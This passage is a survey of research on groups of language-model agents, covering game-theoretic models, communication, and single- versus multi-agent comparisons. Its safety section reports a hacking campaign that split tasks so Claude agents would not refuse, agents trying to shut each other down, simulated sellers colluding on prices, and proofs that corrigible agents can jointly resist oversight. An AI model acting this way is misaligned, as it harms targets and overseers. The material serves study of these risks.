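# Groups of language-model agents under partial observation: cooperation, competition and what interaction changes

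## What a group of language-model agents is and what each agent can see

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. The model writes a next step, such as a web search, a command or a file edit. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model as new text, and the loop repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by this loop, so a model that only answers one prompt does not count.

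A model's *context* is the text it is given when it chooses its next step. It consists of the instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the results of those steps. Saying that an agent sees or knows a private fact means only that the fact is in its context.

Two or more agents form a *multi-agent system* when each has its own context and what one does can change what another does or sees. Reid and colleagues accept any channel as a link between agents, whether a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English or a folder that both agents read and write. The same model started twice with the same instructions gives two agents, because each copy builds up its own context. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports Anthropic's experiments on groups of its Claude models, lists only context, surrounding software and underlying model as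 what can distinguish one agent from another.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how its programming tool, Claude Code, can run a group of agents. One session, the *team lead*, starts other sessions, assigns tasks and combines the results. Each teammate is a separate instance of Claude with its own context. The team shares a task list, and every agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk that the others write to. If a teammate reads a long error log, the log is in that teammate's context, and the lead sees only what the teammate reports about it.

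### Partial observation

In most such groups, no single agent sees everything relevant to the outcome, a condition called *partial observation*. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where this condition arises in different ways. One task splits the evidence for a question between two agents, and neither can answer it from their half alone. Another gives each of five agents a private calendar and asks them to find a 20-minute slot that suits everyone without publishing their calendars. Only two to five such slots exist. In a third, four to eight agents collect resources on a grid of 15 by 15 or 18 by 18 cells. Each agent sees only the cells around it, and its messages reach teammates one round later.

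The standard mathematical description of these situations is older than language models. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define a *partially observable stochastic game* by these pieces:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set S of states, where a state is a full description of the world at one moment (every file in a repository, every entry in every calendar);
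- a starting distribution b₀, which gives the probability of each initial state;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions; the choices of all agents at one step make up a joint action a;
- for each agent i, a set Oᵢ of observations, the things this agent may get to see;
- a rule P(s′, o | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and produces the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ), one for each agent;
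- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), the score agent i receives for joint action a in state s.

At every step, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward over the game. Agent i never sees the state itself, so it must act on its history, which is its own past observations and actions. A rule that turns histories into actions is a *policy*. For a language-model agent, the context serves as the history and the model serves as the policy. The definition already covers messages, because sending one is an action and receiving one is an observation. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) defines a cooperative version for language models and adds limits on context and response length, which the classical model lacks.

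A single agent in this position can summarize its history as a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, without losing any useful information. With a second agent, this summary is no longer enough, because agent 1 must also predict what agent 2 will do. Agent 2 acts on a history that agent 1 has not seen, and that history includes agent 2's evidence about agent 1. Bernstein and colleagues identify the lack of a shared belief state as the central difficulty, and it is one reason exact solutions are much harder to compute for several agents than for one.

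### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

With one agent (n = 1), the game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual model of one decision-maker with an incomplete view. With several agents that share one reward function, it is a decentralised POMDP, or *Dec-POMDP*, which *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses for current models in cooperative tasks. If two agents' rewards always add up to zero, whatever one gains the other loses.

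Most real situations fall in between. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the reward of an agent with mixed motives as

uᵢ = αᵢ · vᵢ(self) + (1 − αᵢ) · v(collective),

where αᵢ lies between 0 and 1. At αᵢ = 0 only the team's payoff counts for the agent, and at αᵢ = 1 only its own.

The reward functions also determine what counts as a solution. Agents with a shared reward have a best joint plan, at least in principle. When rewards differ, there is generally no plan that is best for every agent, so theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

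A shared reward does not guarantee that agents can use what they see. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and they cannot talk. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If the penalty for splitting up is −2, both should follow their signals, for an average score of 5.36. If only that penalty changes, to −20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, for an average of 0. A planner who saw both signals would average 6 in either case.

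### Two bits and two rooms

A smaller game shows what a message can add and when it adds nothing. Two agents each hold one private bit from separate fair coin flips, so the four states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/4. Each agent's first observation is its own bit. An item lies in room A if the bits match and in room B if they differ. Agent 1 may then send agent 2 a one-bit message, and agent 2 opens a room. Both score 1 if the item is there and 0 if not.

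Without a message, agent 2's bit does not help it find the item. If the bit is 0, for example, the item is in room A when agent 1's bit is also 0 and in room B when agent 1's bit is 1, and the two cases are equally likely. Agent 2 is therefore right half the time whichever room it opens, and agent 1 would do no better in its place. If agent 1 sends its bit, agent 2 can compare the two bits and open the correct room every time, so one bit of communication raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1.

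The agents need a common code. A pair that both read "0" as "1" would do as well as a pair that used the plain meaning, but a mixed pair would always be wrong. Language models that share a human language avoid much of this problem, unless the channel is too narrow for words. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Gemini 3 Pro considers using a light to tell its partner "cat" or "dog". In its written reasoning, it leans towards "on" for the first option, acknowledges that there is no inherent reason to prefer that code to the reverse, and weighs a safe score of 5 against a possible 10.

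Now suppose agent 1 instead scores 1 when agent 2 opens the wrong room. If agent 2 takes the message at face value, agent 1 does best to send the opposite of its bit, and agent 2 is always wrong. If agent 2 expects this and reverses the message, agent 1 does best to tell the truth. In equilibrium, the message can't carry any information about the bit. If some message made one value of the bit more likely than the other, agent 2 could use it to be right more than half the time, leaving agent 1 with an average score below 1/2. But agent 1 can always secure an average of exactly 1/2 by sending the same message whatever its bit is. So agent 2 has no reason to heed the message, and both agents average 1/2, even though the channel has the same capacity as before. Game theorists call this *babbling*.

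When agents' aims partly conflict, some information can still get through. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender knows a number θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a receiver picks a number y. The receiver wants y to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, so the bias b measures how far their aims differ. In equilibrium, however wide the channel, the sender can report only which of N intervals contains θ, and N is at most the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. From 0.25 upwards there is only one interval, so the message carries no information, which is babbling again.

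These results concern agents that always choose their best reply. A language model may tell the truth when lying would benefit it, or believe a message that it has good reason to doubt. We can use the theory to work out which messages the incentives can support, but we need experiments to learn what models do with those messages.

### How groups differ

Groups vary in their rewards, which can range from cooperative to competitive. A group can also be *homogeneous*, with copies of one model, or *heterogeneous*, with different models or levels of ability. Claude Code allows either, since the user can name a model for each teammate. Observation may be full or partial regardless of which models are used. For example, two copies of Claude with different documents in context have the same ability but different knowledge.

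The remaining dimension is which agents may talk to each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish four structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Below, "peer-to-peer" refers to the structure they call "decentralised".

| Structure | Channels | How the group reaches a result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to a final collector only | The collector joins the outputs without comparing them | Agents that each search a different part of a program for bugs |
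| Centralised | Between a team lead and each agent | The lead divides the task, checks the answers and combines them | A main agent with helpers that report only to it |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent to every other | The agents discuss in rounds until they agree | Equals who debate an answer |
| Hybrid | Between lead and agents, plus some direct contact among agents | The lead decides, after exchanges on the side | A Claude Code team |

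The independent structure is barely a group, because no agent affects another before their outputs are combined. It is useful as a control, since any gain it shows must come from running several attempts in parallel.

The structure also affects how an agent has to treat the others. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a defined request and answer, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

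### Where such groups work in 2026

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that by mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely deliberately connected them. They consulted only a selection of firms, so their findings indicate a pattern but can't establish market shares. Coding is the main exception, because commercial tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. In some customer-facing systems, a router agent also passes queries to a specialist agent, which is called a *handoff*. The specialist usually receives the whole original context with the query, and often only one agent is active at a time.

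Agents also meet without anyone planning it. Agents that serve different employees encounter each other in the same documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' personal agents have started to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

Larger or looser groups remain mostly experimental. Claude Code's teams are off by default. Anthropic recommends them for research and review, for new features that teammates can build separately, and for debugging with competing hypotheses. In its own experiments, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, which began with four agents. Its agents have a shared goal, separate computers, a group chat, email and shared documents.

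### A fair comparison with one agent

Whether a group does better than a single agent depends heavily on what information the single agent has. In the two-bit game, a pair that can talk is always right, while an agent with one bit is right half the time. An agent with both bits would also be right every time, so the pair's advantage comes entirely from having the second bit rather than from teamwork.

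A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent the same information as the whole group, the same tools and the same *token budget*, the total amount of text the system may generate (a token is a word or a piece of one). Without an equal token budget, four agents with a full budget each can generate four times as much text, and a single agent might have used the extra text just as well. Kim and colleagues kept prompts and tools identical across one agent and all four group structures. They also matched the maximum total number of iterations, so each team member got fewer than the single agent. This approximates an equal token budget but doesn't guarantee one, because an iteration can produce a line or a page. Chu and colleagues report a narrower measure of communication, which counts the tokens in messages but leaves out each agent's private reasoning.

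Sometimes the single agent is used only for comparison. For a task in which each of four agents holds some of the facts, Anthropic also ran a "solo ceiling", in which one agent had all the facts and decided alone. The gap between the group's score and the solo agent's score measures how much the group loses because its knowledge is spread out. When the facts are kept apart for privacy, as with the calendars, deploying such an agent would mean giving up that privacy. When agents serve different users, the single agent used for comparison is a *coordinator*, which holds every user's request and acts for all of them.

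## The case for many agents and the case for one

Researchers disagree about whether several agents can do better than one agent with the same information and the same token budget. Both sides have proofs as well as experiments. The proofs are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how well one agent uses a long context, how much of the budget each attempt uses and where new information comes from.

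### What more agents could add

Supporters of groups of agents cite four advantages. Agents can specialise, with instructions, tools or a model suited to one part of the job. They can search different places at the same time. An agent that takes over a subtask starts without the logs and dead ends of earlier work in its context. Several attempts at the same step give the system a chance to catch a mistake.

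Dividing a task among several agents may save a lot of time, but it doesn't much reduce the total computation needed. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study idealised language models that each hold one part of an input. They prove that one agent can reproduce any multi-agent procedure with about the same total computation, by simulating each agent in turn. The group can still finish sooner because its agents work at the same time. Suppose 32 agents share a string of 1,024 bits and must find out whether it contains an odd number of ones. Each agent needs about 32 steps for its own share, and combining the results in pairs takes five rounds, so the group finishes in about 37 steps, while a single agent would need about 1,024. A question such as "who is the friend of Ben's boss?" can't be sped up this way,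 because the group must identify the boss before anyone can look up the friend. Adding agents lets the group hold more facts, but it must still do the lookups one after another.

Specialisation seems to matter more than the number of agents. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) find in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that adding copies of one model soon brings little benefit, while mixing models, prompts or tools continues to bring substantial gains. One agent can change its prompt and tools between steps, but it can't use the abilities of a different model.

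### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that the advantage of a group grows with the length of the task. They describe a task by its depth d, the number of steps that must all succeed, and its width w, the number of skills that each step requires. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q, it completes a step with probability s = qʷ and the whole task with probability sᵈ. Now let N agents attempt every step independently. Whenever at least one of them is right, an aggregator picks a right answer with probability r. The group completes the task with probability

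[r(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)]ᵈ.

The proofs use this form, but Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that the printed definition puts r outside the power.

Suppose that s = 0.9, N = 3 and the aggregator never errs. A single agent completes 10 steps 35% of the time and 50 steps 0.5% of the time. The group completes them 99% and 95% of the time. If the group has any advantage, the ratio of its success rate to the single agent's grows without limit as depth increases. As width increases, the ratio levels off at (rN)ᵈ. In this example, the group's own chance of success still falls below one half after about 690 steps, even though the ratio keeps growing with depth.

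The group outperforms a single agent only if its aggregator is reliable enough. If the aggregator picks a right answer only 85% of the time, the group completes each step with probability 0.849, compared with 0.9 for one agent, and the gap widens with every step.

Tang and colleagues also leave compute out of the formula, although the group makes at least three calls for each call by the single agent. If one agent could try every step three times and choose by the same rule, the formula would give it the same success rate. So the proof supports repeated attempts, whether or not different agents make them. Anchan and Sen observe that the single agent in this model is as accurate at the last step as at the first, so the proof doesn't depend on a fresh context either. The assumption that attempts fail independently is also doubtful for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

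Tang and colleagues compared one agent with debating groups of four to six, counting the agent that wrote the final answer. All the agents used Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The tasks were 900 arithmetic problems, with depth and width from 2 to 4, and 2,500 essays of 4 to 20 sentences that had to include given keywords. The groups' advantage grew with depth and width, but more with depth. In the essays, writing quality differed by only about 5%, but the single agent more often failed the constraints, for example by leaving out keywords. The groups generated far more text, so their advantage may have come from debate, extra computation or both.

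The debaters also exchanged whole solutions instead of settling each step before starting the next. If N agents independently produce whole solutions, each right with probability sᵈ, the chance that at least one is right is at most N times sᵈ, so three agents can be at most three times as successful as one, however deep the task. The unlimited growth in the formula requires a choice at every step.

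Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built MAKER, a system that completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each agent works out a single move and sees only the information needed for it. Several agents work out each move, and the system accepts the first answer to lead by k votes.

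Suppose that each vote is right 99% of the time, that votes are independent and that all wrong votes agree with one another. A single agent without voting has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move wins once it leads by k votes, the wrong move wins with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). With a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a million, which gives a 36% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99% and takes about four votes per move on average.

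According to Anchan and Sen, the error rate per step in MAKER stayed flat as the puzzle grew, and Meyerson and colleagues attribute single agents' failures to their growing context. The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well because the disc positions are a short summary of everything that matters for the next move, and the designers can specify every subtask in advance. Few office or coding tasks have either property. MAKER is also a weak example of interaction, since its agents each answer one small question and never discuss anything, but its success is evidence for small contexts and repeated attempts.

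### Groups that search

Agents that look for information interact more, and larger groups can make work harder for their members. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, identify three causes: each agent has more to read, useful results get lost among poor ones, and some agents crash. Their system, ScaleMAS, replaces direct messages with a shared store that works somewhat like the web. An agent can publish finished work with references to the messages it built on, search the store, or open a particular message. Each search returns a limited number of results, however large the group is. ScaleMAS ranks each message by its relevance plus a weight that rises when later messages cite it and decays over time.

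With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to sixteen raised accuracy from 38.1% to 65.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose evidence is scattered across a large collection of documents. Accuracy on a set of theorem-proving problems rose from 24.0% to 56.0%. When fixing bugs in real software, the gains stopped after eight agents. Qi and colleagues report that in further tests, performance kept rising up to 128 agents.

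On the software task, four ScaleMAS agents solved 80% of the problems with 15.3 million tokens per problem, while eight agents that could not communicate needed 28.3 million to reach the same score. On BrowseComp-Plus, eight ScaleMAS agents reached 60%, while sixteen agents that all read one shared context reached 26% with about the same number of tokens. Because these comparisons account for token use, they are better evidence for communication than the rise from one agent to sixteen, where each agent had the same step limit and a group could therefore take more steps in total than a single agent. Part of the lead over unconnected agents was already there with one ScaleMAS agent, which used the store as a private notebook, so that part comes from keeping good notes rather than from communication.

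Anthropic compared a group of agents with independent agents in a search for security flaws in real software. The group's 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw.

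Most of this difference may come from where the agents looked. The independent agents were told to stay within the core code of each project, while the group could go anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the cost per flaw to be similar. The group and the independent agents both found 12 of the same flaws, so the group missed 9 of the independent agents' 21. A user who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would run both. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search without being told to. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search, but its experiment doesn't yet show lower costs on the same code.

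### Why messages lose information

The argument for one agent starts from the fact that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this precise. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M a message that an agent computes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much C reduces our uncertainty about Y. We can split the information that C and M together provide in two ways:

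I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).

The second term on the left is the information that M adds for someone who already has C. It is zero, because M depends only on C and perhaps on some randomness unrelated to Y. The last term on the right is the information that C adds for someone who has only M, and it can't be negative. Therefore

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

This is the *data processing inequality*. It implies that the lowest error rate achievable from the full context C is no higher than the lowest achievable from the message M, because an agent with C could write M itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it.

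In the two-bit game, an agent with both bits has one bit of information about which room holds the item. A colleague who has seen neither learns nothing about the room if the agent passes on only the first bit, but gets all of that information if the agent names the room. No message computed from the two bits can carry more information about the room than the bits themselves.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend the argument to whole networks of planners, workers and reviewers. All the agents may see a common signal B, such as the user's request and the retrieved documents, and an agent v may also receive a private signal Zᵥ from outside, such as the result of a database query. The agents pass messages along the network's links, and the last one takes an action. Ao and colleagues prove that, for any loss function, no such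 network has a lower average loss than the *Bayes risk* of all these signals together, which is the lowest average loss an ideal decision-maker could achieve with them. If the agents share only B and get no new signals, adding more agents only changes how the same evidence is compressed and passed on.

They also calculate how much accuracy is lost when an agent's message is vague. Suppose an agent's evidence makes an event either 90% or 60% likely, equally often, and it writes "probably yes" in both cases. The recipient can only infer a probability of 75%. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), the extra loss is the average squared difference between the two agents' probabilities, which here is 0.15², or 0.0225. The first agent could avoid this loss by including its probability in the message.

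### What the theorems leave out

These results concern how much information a context contains about the answer, not how much computation it takes to find it. A mathematics problem determines its own answer, so a context that contains the problem already contains all the information about the answer, even if no model can solve it. A message with an intermediate result adds no information about the answer, but it can save the next agent a long calculation. The inequality also doesn't account for token use, so the claim that one agent is better with the same number of tokens depends on the experiments.

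The inequality doesn't apply to agents that make their own observations. In the original two-bit game, where each agent holds one bit, let C be agent 1's context. Neither C nor the message M carries any information about the room by itself, yet agent 2 can find the item by combining M with its own bit. This doesn't violate the inequality, which limits what agent 2 can learn from M alone.

The theorem of Ao and colleagues still holds here, but its central decision-maker must have both bits. In practice, an agent that runs a program, opens a file or queries a database gets a new signal. A single agent has that signal only if it does the same, which it may be able to do if the facts aren't private and it has enough time and room in its context. The theorem's model also draws private signals from fixed probability distributions, so an agent doesn't choose what to look for, whereas that choice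 was most of the work in Anthropic's flaw search.

Ao and colleagues conclude that an additional stage can help if it brings in new signals, preserves information that would otherwise be lost, or provides a check that isn't redundant. Even an ideal decision-maker can therefore benefit from running a program to see whether it works. It would gain nothing from having another copy of the model reread the same code, although real models sometimes notice on a second reading what they missed on the first.

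The sceptics' argument also assumes that a single agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% with a short context to 69.7% with 32,000 tokens. They weigh such losses against those from handoffs between agents to predict when dividing a task helps. Tran and Kiela acknowledged the problem and tested it by deliberately damaging the context. When they replaced 30% of the single agent's tokens with random ones, it still did better than a chain of agents, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but they found no such reversal when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. Random damage is only a rough substitute for a context that has become long through an agent's own work.

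### Tests at equal budgets

In their main experiment, Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of group the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer. They used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and require several linked facts. In the sequential group, a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. In the ensemble, agents work independently and a judge picks one of their answers. The table gives average accuracy over all models and questions, in per cent.

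| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela disregard the result at 100 tokens because the models can't produce useful reasoning with so few. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent clearly leads. At 10,000, it matches three of the five groups, though it usually used fewer tokens than they did, since no system had to use the full limit. The results therefore support a single agent as the default for such questions because it uses fewer tokens, but they don't show that it is always more accurate.

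The single agent and the sequential group often failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, both were right on 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the group was right on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to the answer and sometimes away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final reply. None of these agents had tools, so they could make no new observations, and the theorem therefore applies to this experiment.

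Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, examine groups whose members differ only in instructions, tools and position. They have one agent play all the roles in turn within a single conversation. Because the model stays the same, it can reuse its stored calculations for earlier text instead of reprocessing it for each role. According to Anchan and Sen's summary, the single agent matched the group. The method doesn't extend efficiently to groups that mix models, because one model can't use another's stored calculations.

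*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that automatically design groups of agents with *self-consistency*, a baseline in which one model answers a question five times and the most common answer is used. The baseline usually matched or beat the groups, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exceptions were hard mathematics problems, where groups built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better.

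Many of the groups were just more expensive versions of the baseline. In one system, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately and unanimously in more than 90% of cases. Giving them specialist roles didn't help, as a team of plain "assistants" scored 54.4% and a team of specialists scored 53.4%. Another system searched for good designs and produced 14, but 7 of them just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. But self-consistency also makes repeated attempts, much like the independent structure, so its success is evidence for trying more than once and against discussion and elaborate roles.

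Whether a group of agents comes out ahead can depend on the baseline. *PACE* (2026) combines nine studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. The groups beat the baseline in 35% of the comparisons and were 2.6 percentage points behind it on average. In one of those studies, the groups were 4.5 points ahead of a single run of the model but 3.1 points behind a majority vote over several runs. The 35% covers only the systems that researchers chose to test, so it doesn't give the odds that a new system will beat its baseline on a different task.

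A well-designed group can do far better than any of these averages. Jwalapuram and colleagues created a task that should suit several agents. The task is to work out which investor reached a certain profit or loss first or last, given a long table of share prices and the trades of several investors. With GPT-5, self-consistency scored 57.0%. Only two of the automatically designed groups improved on this significantly, by 4.3 and 6.0 points, at 2.5 and 1.9 times the cost. The researchers then designed a group by hand. One agent identifies the structure of the question, others extract the relevant prices for each investor, and others calculate from those short extracts. Ordinary code starts the agents in parallel and compares the final results. This group scored 96.5% at about the same cost as self-consistency.

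The same design raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B only from 26.1% to 36.1% and didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making errors in retrieval and calculation. We also can't credit the whole improvement with GPT-5 to having several agents, because the code took over the coordination and the final comparison. A single agent that used the same code and cleared its context between investors would more directly test whether having several agents helps.

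## The case that safe agents can form an unsafe group

Developers mostly train and test models one at a time. Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation, an organisation concerned with how AI systems interact, argue that such tests can't show that a group will be safe. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that many safety properties fail to *compose*. A group may lack a safety property that each of its members has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has alone.

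One of his examples is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless. Other Claude agents carried out these tasks and had little reason to refuse them, even if they would have refused the whole campaign.

A single counterexample is enough to prove that testing each agent individually doesn't guarantee a safe group. The claim that interaction tends to make well-behaved agents behave badly is much stronger, and to support it, researchers need to compare groups with single agents doing the same work.

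### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In the incident that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, one agent complained that another's frequent updates were blocking its queue and that the other had ignored its requests to pause.
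- *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when Claude agents with incompatible tasks in one codebase tried to shut each other down.
- *Collusion* is cooperation where we don't want it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that three simulated sellers raised their prices or kept them high in 4 of 15 runs.

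Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive one another or fail to reach a deal |
| Network effects | A small change to one agent or link alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choice of agents, favours harmful behaviour |
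| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss gains that all of them want |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a whole with new goals or abilities |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers gain new openings, such as an intrusion that spreads from agent to agent |

Most of these factors can operate whatever the agents' goals are. Private information, for example, can cause miscoordination in a team and conflict between rivals. Even well-trained agents can come into conflict, since two agents that each serve their own user faithfully may work against each other if the users' interests clash. The taxonomy shows what to look for but doesn't estimate how often each failure happens.

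### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets humans oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible.

The case starts from an older model with one agent, which can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Only the human knows how much the action is worth to them. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. Acting at once averages 0.5, and switching off gives 0. If the human approves the action only when it is worth 2, waiting averages 1, so an uncertain agent has a reason to accept oversight.

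The smallest example with two agents appears in an earlier version of the paper. In it, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. In each cell below, the first number is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
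| **Agent 1 switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. Agent 1 is therefore individually corrigible by the definition Agrawal and colleagues use, and so is agent 2. But if agent 2 acts, agent 1 gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both act. The group counts as corrigible only if waiting is a best choice for every agent in every equilibrium, so this group is not corrigible.

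The group fails only if the agents are suspicious enough of each other. If agent 1 thinks the other will act with probability p and otherwise wait, acting is worth 4 − p and waiting is worth 6 − 4p, so acting is better only when p is above two thirds. Both agents do best when both wait, so a trustworthy promise to wait could solve the problem.

The published version has a harder case in which the agents' real payoffs are identical and only their beliefs differ. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, approving a lone campaign worth u with probability 1/(1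 + e⁻ᵘ), which is 73% for a campaign worth 1 and 27% for one worth −1.

Acting alone, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 and agent 2 expects 0.40. But agent 1 can raise its expectation to 0.41 by launching, because this stops the manager from running only the other campaign. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and by their own estimates it leaves both worse off than if both had waited.

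The margins are small because the example lies close to a boundary. With these settings, a lone agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, because the other agent's action then adds the same amount whatever the first agent does. A small departure from this rule can matter. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would expect to add 0.55 when the other agent launched, which is above the 0.5 limit, so it would launch too. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other ways of combining values, so they regard the simple sum as the exception.

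The failure in the advertising game also depends on a fallible manager. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting could never do worse than acting, whatever the agents believed. The agents in the model choose at the same moment, can't talk and never revise their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that communication might help agents agree to wait, though it might also let them mislead each other. The proof shows that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but not how often language models get into such situations.

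### Simulated organisations

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the bolder claim by giving the same 12 jobs to a single agent and to a group of agents built on the same model. Ten of the jobs were consulting requests modelled on large US enforcement cases. One was a request for ways a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The group's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated their discussion before writing its own proposal.

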